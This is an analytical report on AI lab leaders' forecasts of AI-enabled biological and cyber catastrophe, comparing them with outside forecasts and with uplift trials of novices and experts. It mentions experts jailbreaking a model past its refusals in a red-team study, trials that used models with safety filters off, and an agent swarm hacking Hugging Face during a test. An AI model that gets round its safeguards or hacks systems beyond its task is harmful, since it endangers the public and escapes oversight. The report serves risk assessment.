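# What AI lab leaders have predicted about near-term AI-enabled catastrophe

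## The July 2023 Senate testimony and what it predicted

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out a large biological attack. Since 2023, several heads of the companies or divisions that build the most capable AI models have publicly warned that AI could soon help people cause large-scale deaths or damage, mainly through biology and cyberattacks. Amodei's testimony is the best known of these warnings to give a timeframe, and he has returned to the subject in later essays.

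Amodei had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic, which released Claude 2 in the month of the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, said the aim was to get from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified beside Amodei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared before the subcommittee in May, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office.

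### The written forecast

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them. The short-term risks, which were already present or about to be, included breaches of privacy and copyright, bias, factual errors, and propaganda. The medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI systems might be so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse them "to cause large-scale destruction", particularly in biology. He thought the same skills could also shift the balance of power between nations. He gave no date for the long-term risks, which would come from systems that act on their own and at the extreme included a threat to humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to focus mostly on the medium-term risks.

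Amodei based his dates partly on how fast AI systems were growing in power. He measured a system's power, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it by their speed and by the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five a year, that speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Together, these rates imply growth by a factor of roughly 6 to 20 a year, or 32 to 400 over two years and about 180 to 8,000 over three. Amodei did not say how much growth a model would need to master a given scientific task, so his step from growth to danger was a judgement based on watching earlier models improve. He recalled, as an example, that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke.

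The other support came from a six-month study in which Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to learn whether AI could fill in the difficult steps of weapons production that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. Amodei reported that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published the day after the hearing, gives a little more detail. Experts and staff spent more than 150 hours probing a model through a private interface without the monitoring that Anthropic ran on its public product. The experts also learned to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it past its trained refusals. The model often produced expert-level knowledge in some of the areas they tried, but not in most. There were signs that larger models were more capable, which connects the study to the growth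 argument.

Anthropic briefed officials and other laboratories but kept the details from the public as too sensitive, so most readers had to take the result on trust. The study also did not establish how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. Researchers call this difference uplift, and it is the quantity that matters most to the forecast. Anthropic judged the effect "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and listed a measured comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run.

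Amodei extrapolated from this finding and saw "a substantial risk" that in two to three years AI systems could supply every missing piece, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". That could greatly widen the range of people with "the technical capability to conduct a large-scale biological attack".

Amodei was forecasting what models could do without safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters that block its outputs. Anthropic had already built some into its public model, so what an ordinary customer could get out of Claude in 2026 would not test the forecast. It is harder to say how much protection would satisfy his condition about guardrails. He told the senators that private action was not enough, and he asked for tighter control of the chip supply, compulsory safety tests before release and public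 money for the science of testing. On a strict reading, then, good filters at a few companies would not meet the condition. He warned in his written testimony that bad actors could build their own AI, steal a model from a company's servers or repurpose an openly released one.

Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model, so anyone can remove the safeguards its maker built in. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei grants that the open models released by then carried "relatively limited" risks, but he objects to the direction open release was taking. A company that keeps control of a model can monitor how people use it, modify the model and cut off users. It loses those options once the files are public.

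### What the senators and the public heard

In his opening remarks, Amodei repeated the forecast almost word for word, but replaced the condition about guardrails with a phrase about AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". The unofficial *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), published four days later, has the same wording, so the Senate's editors did not cut the condition.

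Under questioning, Amodei was sometimes firmer than in his written testimony. He called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than "a substantial risk". Near the end, Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do immediately. In his answer, Amodei named 2025 and 2026, and "maybe even some chance of 2024". He again made his warning conditional, saying "we're going to have a really bad time" if nothing was in place to restrain what people could do with AI systems. He never gave a numerical probability.

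Press reports followed the speech more than the document. The quotations in several of them have the spoken phrase "AI tools", where the written text has "AI systems", and the missing condition went missing again:

- The Washington Times (2023) kept both the "substantial risk" and the two to three years, but opened with the much stronger statement that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons".
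- The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023), which the business paper IBJ reprinted, gave the date as "in as little as two years". Amodei's remark about restraining AI does appear in the article, but many paragraphs away, in a passage on regulation.
- Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) had AI "helping to produce weapons of mass destruction", with neither a date nor a condition.
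- Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) lost the date too, at least in the version that TRT World ran as *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Its quotation about AI filling in some steps stops just before "incompletely and unreliably", though the article does add that AI could not yet help to build a weapon.
- Kasperowicz (2023), in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, a Fox News report, stayed closer to Amodei's meaning. He wrote that AI could be a few years from giving bad actors the capacity for an attack.

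The Washington Post article also mentioned sceptics who thought that hyping the power of AI could help companies sell it. Amodei did have a product to sell, but he had also written that strict testing might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", which is an unusual position for someone trying to sell AI. His motives do not determine whether he was right, and his predictions were specific enough for others to check.

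### Capability claims and event claims

Most of the confusion in the coverage comes from treating two kinds of prediction as one. A capability claim is a prediction that AI will be able to help someone do a harmful thing by a given date, such as "by 2026 a model will be able to guide a novice through the hard steps." An event claim is a prediction that the harmful thing will happen by then, such as "by 2026 terrorists will have used a model to start an epidemic."

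Claims about what AI could help someone do need different evidence from claims that an attack will happen. A capability claim can be true even if no attack occurs, because an attack also requires someone who wants to commit it, can get the materials and goes unnoticed long enough to carry it out. Several years without an attack would therefore count heavily against a prediction that one will happen, but only slightly against a capability claim. An attack by someone who had consulted a chatbot would also be weak evidence for the capability claim, since the attacker might be a trained biologist who would have managed without it.

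Amodei made a claim about capability: he wrote about what AI systems "will be able to" do and about people with the "technical capability" to attack, but he did not write that anyone would attack. He came closest to predicting an event when he wrote of a "really bad time", but he did not name one. Anthropic's post is less precise. It describes risks that "may be actualized in the next two to three years", which a reader could take as a forecast of attacks. Amodei also did not say how many deaths would make an attack "large-scale". For event claims, this report uses "mass-casualty event" to mean one that kills about 100 people or more.

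The window for Amodei's prediction ran from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026, two to three years after the hearing. Counting by the calendar years he named aloud would extend it to the end of December 2026. If the capability arrived before the window opened, he would have been right about the substance but too cautious about the date. If it never arrived, that would be evidence against his prediction but would not refute it, because "a substantial risk" might not materialize.

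### Five claims to check

What Amodei said about biology contains three claims that could fare differently, and he made two more about other fields.

Amodei predicted that models would supply all the missing knowledge, where the models of 2023 supplied only some. It would be evidence for this if specialists tested a model with its safeguards switched off and found its answers correct and reliable on every hard step. It would be evidence against it if the best models of mid-2026 still failed at a necessary step, or mixed right and wrong answers so much that a beginner could not tell them apart. High marks in a biology exam are weaker evidence than they look, because exams mostly test textbook knowledge and Amodei's claim is about knowledge that textbooks don't contain.

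**Many more people become able to mount a large attack.** This does not follow from the claim about knowledge, because a person with perfect instructions may still lack the materials or the practised hands. In his spoken remarks, Amodei called the scarcity of expert knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", which implies that there are others. The whole forecast depends on whether lack of knowledge is the barrier that holds most people back. The best evidence would be an experiment in which some novices work with AI and others with the internet alone, on harmless tasks that require the same skills. The results would support Amodei if the AI group did much better across the whole chain of work, not just on written answers. He never said how many people he meant by "many more" or how little training they would have. Anthropic later set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous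 ability at which a company must add stronger safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg) describes this threshold as covering models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy such weapons.

Amodei's forecast is that the danger holds where safeguards are absent. To check this, testers have to compare the same model with and without its safeguards. If it gives dangerous help only when they are off, the condition was right. The same goes for an open-weight model that gives such help after someone has altered it. If the model is useless to an attacker even without safeguards, the forecast is wrong. If attackers get the help they want from models whose safeguards are on, Amodei's condition is too reassuring. Refusals from a public chatbot are not evidence either way about the underlying model.

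**Similar misuse may be possible with cyberattacks, chemistry and nuclear technology.** Amodei hedged this prediction most. He wrote that Anthropic "suspect" such misuse "may be possible", which a single well-documented case would confirm. Earlier in the same text, he feared misuse "on a grand scale" in all these fields, as part of what AI might bring in two to three years. This stronger claim is the one worth testing, field by field. Evidence for it would be people of modest skill using AI to do serious damage that was previously beyond them, or controlled tests showing that they could. Merely saving time for experts would not count. Cyberattacks should be the easiest to judge, because they are frequent and victims and security firms keep records of them.

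**AI brings major scientific insights in the same period.** Amodei expected that AI systems "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across many sciences and branches of engineering within the same two to three years. He did not make this prediction conditional on guardrails. Specialists in several fields crediting AI with an essential part in discoveries they consider major would be evidence for it. It would count against the prediction if, by July 2026, AI had only sped up coding and paperwork, or had made important contributions in just one discipline. Amodei derived the benefit and the danger from the same extrapolation, so the record in open science can test his growth argument without anyone handling a weapon. The test is only partial, because a model can be brilliant at problems it can solve on paper and still be of little use in laboratory work.

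## What lab leaders have said since, and how outside forecasts compare

In 2023 Amodei forecast only what AI would make possible, but in January 2026 he also forecast what people would do with it. *The Adolescence of Technology* warned of "a serious risk of a major attack" with biological weapons over a few years, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have also issued warnings, and in 2026 they too put dates on some of them.

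### Amodei: ability and motive

Amodei argued that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose, unlike most people who want to kill strangers. He listed some exceptions, including Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But he noted that even they did not use a contagious agent, which he thought was beyond their abilities. He feared that a model able to guide an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months would give a "disturbed loner" the skill of a trained virologist.

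Amodei did not expect an attack as soon as one became widely possible: "in fact, I would bet against that." He described a danger that accumulates over millions of people and several years. If, hypothetically, one AI user in a hundred million attempted such an attack each year, a billion users would produce ten attempts a year. At a rate a thousand times lower, they would produce one a century. Nobody knows the real rate, and the size of the risk depends heavily on it.

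Some critics had said in 2023 that models offered nothing that Google did not. Amodei replied that by the end of that year models were clearly going beyond Google on some steps. Others said that models taught theory but could not help anyone all the way to a weapon. In response, he cited Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements, which suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

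Amodei thought the best objection, which he had rarely heard, was that the people who would gain most from AI's help may not want this kind of weapon. It could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and the work takes more patience than most disturbed people have. He granted all this but called it "very flimsy protection", because motives change, organised terrorists can be patient, and a single success would be enough. His reply is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. He also cautioned that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". In September 2025 he gave his best-known estimate, a 25% chance of AI going very badly, without setting a deadline or defining "badly".

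In January Amodei gave cyberattacks only a paragraph, because he thought they were much less likely to kill people and that defenders had a better chance of keeping up. By June they had become his main evidence. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that the danger to computer security was real, and that biological risks "may soon follow".

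Amodei gave his most precise deadline in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a capability claim, and its window runs from March to September 2027. The argument about ability and motive doesn't apply here, because agents pursuing a goal nobody gave them could cause this damage without a malicious person being involved.

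### Altman: wide-ranging worries, few dates

Altman had already voiced many worries about AI before Amodei testified. Shin (2023) collected his remarks up to June 2023 in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*. Altman had told Fox News that an AI able to design new pathogens or hack into computers would be scary. He had also said that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", although accidental misuse worried him more in the short term.

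He was more systematic in July 2025, when an audience member at a conference on bank regulation asked what kept him up at night. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), his first answer was that "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" and uses it to make a bioweapon, bring down the power grid or rob the financial system before anyone else can defend against it. He was less concerned about people losing control of AI, but he also feared that society might come to depend on systems it does not understand. His first scenario requires AI well beyond human intelligence, so it was not a claim about the models of 2025. But he added that those models' biological and cyber abilities were "getting quite significant", and complained that the world was not taking OpenAI's warnings seriously.

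Two months later he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that people could misuse AI to engineer a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, according to Storyboard18's *AI misuse could trigger COVID-style pandemic, warns OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. In October 2025 he made a direct prediction: "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology." He immediately added that earlier technologies had done the same, according to a16z's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He gave no date and no measure of "really bad", so almost any outcome would fit his prediction.

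Altman's most-quoted warning came in April 2026, when Axios (2026) reported that senior business and government figures feared a "world-shaking cyberattack this year". "I think that's totally possible," Altman said. The adjective "world-shaking" was Axios's, and Altman did not say how likely such an attack was. In his own, milder forecast, he suspected that the next year would bring "significant threats we have to mitigate from cyber". He said that terrorists using AI to create new pathogens was "no longer a theoretical thing", then hedged that it might not be theoretical "for much longer".

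By September 2026 Altman's emphasis had changed. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a post in which he named two ways AI could go very badly. Humans could lose control of it, which had worried him less than misuse a year before, or it could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. In an Axios interview that month, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he said that "it has all gone quite well so far" but expected the next generation of models to be "sobering for everybody".

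### Hassabis: shorter and shorter deadlines

In 2025 Hassabis mostly described a dilemma about misuse without giving a timeline. He told TIME, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that his two main worries were misuse by bad actors and the risk from AI itself. In June he told CNN, in a report carried by ABC 17 News, that the hard part was keeping powerful systems from bad actors while leaving them open to everyone else. That December he said that AI attacks on infrastructure were "probably almost already happening now". He declines to give interviewers a percentage for the probability of a catastrophe and says only that it is not zero.

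Hassabis began to attach timeframes to his warnings in 2026. In May he predicted that AI could accelerate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats over the next 12 to 18 months, according to the reporter's paraphrase in Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn't shying away from AI's biggest questions* (2026). He went further in July, saying that within 18 months dangerous cyber abilities, and far graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist in open-source models that no government controls, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His own essay, published the same day, is more cautious. In the passage in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for urgent action*, he writes that nuclear and biological risks "may soon emerge", but doesn't give a number of months.

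Secondhand reports can change the dates that lab leaders give. In a 2026 interview with the news site Semafor, Hassabis called cyberattacks a "warning shot" and said that biological, nuclear and other risks would come "maybe in the next couple of years". *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a newsletter from The AI Corner, quotes these words under a heading that drops the "maybe" and gives the timing as "in 2 to 3 years".

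In October 2026, Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026), spoke at a summit in Dublin. According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he said that AI systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger hacking incidents could happen within a year or two if security did not catch up.

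| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Window | Kind of claim | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Altman | "Really bad stuff" | None | Event | "I expect" |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei | Major biological attack | A few years | Event | "Serious risk" |
| Apr 2026 | Altman | World-shaking cyberattack | To end of 2026 | Event | "Totally possible" |
| Apr 2026 | Altman | Terrorists able to create pathogens with AI | Now or soon | Capability | None |
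| May 2026 | Hassabis | AI accelerates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | To May–Nov 2027 | Capability | "Could" |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Biological risks follow cyber risks | "Soon" | Capability | "May" |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | Biological and nuclear dangers in open-source models | To Jan 2028 | Capability | "Could" |
| Sept 2026 | Amodei | Agent swarm able to take over the internet | Mar–Sept 2027 | Capability | "Could" |
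| Oct 2026 | Hassabis | Bigger AI hacking incidents, unless security improves | To Oct 2027–Oct 2028 | Event | "Could" |

Of the dated forecasts, only Altman's answer about a cyberattack "this year" expires in 2026. The dates for biological danger are hard to reconcile. Amodei's testimony put the danger no later than July 2026, yet in May and July of that year Hassabis still placed it up to 18 months ahead. Amodei may have set his date too early, or the two men may have different levels of danger in mind, since neither has said exactly what a model would have to do to count as dangerous.

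### The letter on DNA orders

The leaders do agree on one remedy, screening orders for synthetic DNA. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a joint letter in support of it in June 2026, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Amodei had pointed out in January that no US federal rule required makers of synthetic DNA to check orders for pathogens. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that they should have caught.

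Screening would work no matter which model an attacker had used, including an open-weight model without safeguards. It would also demand little of the signatories, because DNA suppliers would bear the burden. Amodei wanted screening in addition to safeguards on AI models.

### Are the warnings hype?

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. In November 2025 he said Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Meta had its own stake in 2023, since it was giving its models away and strict rules on open release would have hurt it.

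Another suspicion is that lab leaders' warnings help them commercially. Axios, which disclosed its own commercial agreement with OpenAI, noted that Altman "has every reason to hype the technology" to raise money at higher valuations. In September 2026 he called the coming models sobering and, four days later, said that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* observed of the two messages that "OpenAI needs both of them believed". In August 2026, Altman had himself complained about doom-laden talk from his rivals.

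Amodei wrote that Anthropic's advocacy "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". In the June essay, he answered that people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He rejected the view, which he said was popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". That view's popularity is evidence against the idea that warnings help sell AI, because it means many people in the industry think the warnings hurt it.

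If the leaders were after favourable rules, their proposals should favour their own companies. Amodei backed transparency laws in California and New York, and in January he stressed that the drafting had tried to exempt smaller companies. In June he proposed letting the government block the release of any model above a certain size that failed outside testing, including Anthropic's own. The largest companies would bear most of that burden, although they could also afford it more easily than a newcomer just above the size threshold. Altman has asked for much less. In October 2025 he said that "most regulation probably has a lot of downside" and wanted careful testing only for extremely superhuman models. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics who called OpenAI's later policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", which is close to the opposite of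 LeCun's complaint.

LeCun's charge fits Hassabis's July warning somewhat better, because limits on open-source models would remove competitors to the models Google sells. But Hassabis also told Axios that risks would come from the major labs' own future systems. Readers may also need to discount the strength of his language slightly, because in May he said he had chosen his words to provoke more urgency among governments, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports.

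Acting on the warnings has also cost money, at least at Anthropic. The filters that block dangerous biological answers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, according to Amodei, and a competitor can save that money by leaving them out. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos because of the harm it could do to computer security. Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, because the decision advertised how powerful the model was and the company later made an equally powerful one available to some customers, as ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* notes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model.

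Public hostility is harder to count as a downside of the industry's warnings. Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) reports that attackers targeted Altman's home twice in one week in April 2026, and that he wrote afterwards that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. It does not connect the attacks to the warnings.

On balance, the warnings bring the companies attention and political influence, while acting on them takes time and reduces revenue. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than speeches, and Anthropic has made more of them than marketing alone would require. Sincere people can still be wrong, so it helps to compare their forecasts with those of people who have less at stake.

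### What outside forecasters expect

In 2026 the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 researchers, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 12%, or roughly 3% a year if spread evenly. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The botnet that Amodei described in September would meet that definition even if nobody died, so the 12% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death.

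In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts, and "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, the narrower question of how likely humans were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Even then, the median expert thought compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on models would reduce the risk to about 0.4%, which supports the remedy in the leaders' letter.

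These numbers are compatible with what Amodei wrote in January. A risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 7% over five years, which many people would call serious when the outcome is an epidemic. But the chance of no such epidemic in any single year is 98.5%, so betting against an immediate attack is also right. A quiet year is very weak evidence about which risk estimate is correct, because it has a 99.7% chance of happening if the annual risk is 0.3% and a 98.5% chance if the risk is 1.5%.

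Most of the forecasters expected that a model would first pass the test after 2030. OpenAI's o3 passed it by April 2025, before the institute published the study. Taken literally, their answers implied that the higher risk already applied. But they had been imagining a model some years away, which would probably have many other abilities too. If the test was easier than they thought, passing it should raise the risk by less than they said.

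That early arrival fits a wider pattern. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but models reached 94% by September.

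Company leaders' commercial interest has therefore not made them worse than outsiders at forecasting AI progress. Their dates for new capabilities deserve more weight than accusations of hype suggest, with a small allowance for optimism. Todd scored forecasts of progress, not of attacks, so those scores don't justify giving the leaders' predictions of attacks the same weight.

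## Controlled tests of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

Amodei's 2023 testimony was about what AI would enable people to do, which researchers can test without waiting for an attack. They usually run an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar in talent and experience on average, so a big enough gap between their results is probably due to the AI.

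Participants answer questions, write a plan, or do harmless laboratory work that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Questions measure knowledge, but an expert has already worked out what to ask. People who write a plan have to find the important problems themselves, but graders only read the plan, so they may give it high marks despite a mistake that would make it fail in practice. Laboratory work exposes such mistakes. It also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong, which are hard to learn from text.

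### The first trials

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had 36 people with varying experience plan a fictional attack. Some had one of two AI models, and the others had only the internet. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those made with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it. The models still had their safeguards, and their refusals hindered the participants.

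Also in January 2024, OpenAI published a larger trial with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. AI raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but again neither gain was statistically significant. The experts' larger gain suggested that people need some knowledge to use the answers well.

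### Virology questions and written plans

By 2025 the best models could provide much more information. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in its survey, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The knowledge it tests is hard to find by searching the web, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Later models have widened the gap. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% in 2026, against 22% for the experts, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of the model.

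The experts scored low partly because each question has several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies all the true ones. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for the internet-only group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4.

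That result fits Amodei's remark that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success", but the trial graded plans and didn't measure how likely they were to succeed. Someone who gets 63% of a plan right will still fail if the rest includes an essential step. In a trial of an earlier model, which Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. The groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could have shifted the average.

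Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found an even larger effect on tasks done at a computer. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. Most of the other 47, who could program, did one task each, either with AI or without it. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87.

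Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce and may have been overruling correct answers.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The most informative test of Amodei's claim is in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the study put 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

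The study randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups received four hours of training in using AI beforehand, but none in biology. Participants were given a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, a harmless model of the work involved in making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

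Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on some other measures. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the AI group. P is the probability of an advantage at least that large for the AI group if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
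|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Kept cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Kept cells growing, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core sequence, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines the results of all five tasks. They are more sensitive than a count of how many people finished, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it weaker evidence. The model gave about an 86% probability that AI helps at least somewhat with a typical task of this kind.

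People with AI also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, so counting only the people who finished could miss a real benefit.

The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect. The interval for the core sequence runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial could not rule out Amodei's doubling, although a tripling lies just outside the range. A trial with so few finishers would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

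The trial had so little statistical power because the work was harder than anyone expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Todd found that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress in general, but here they overestimated how much the models would help people in the lab.

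Part of the problem was that the models often made errors on a task that required exact technical details, and a novice may not know enough to spot them. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but people who used AI more did not do better at that task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that it was useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

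Novices might do worse outside the trial, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But AI might help a determined person more than it helped the participants, since that person could take longer and learn to use the models better. The trial also ended four weeks after Amodei's prediction window opened in July 2025, so it provides little evidence of what people could do with the models available when the window closed a year later.

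The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, helped pay for the trial. Hong and colleagues consulted their funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. They also registered their main measure in advance, which would have made it hard to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### Trials with newer models

Anthropic's later tests have mostly involved specialists. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who used the model scored an average of 0.64 for their written plans, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the experts' gain in OpenAI's 2024 trial. However, graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

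Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by giving expert teams two stand-in problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Both results are opinions about how much time the model saved, not measured differences between groups. No team had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

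Trends are hard to trace across these studies because the participants, tasks and scoring keep changing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether a model materially improves a non-expert's ability to plan an attack, compared with public tools alone.

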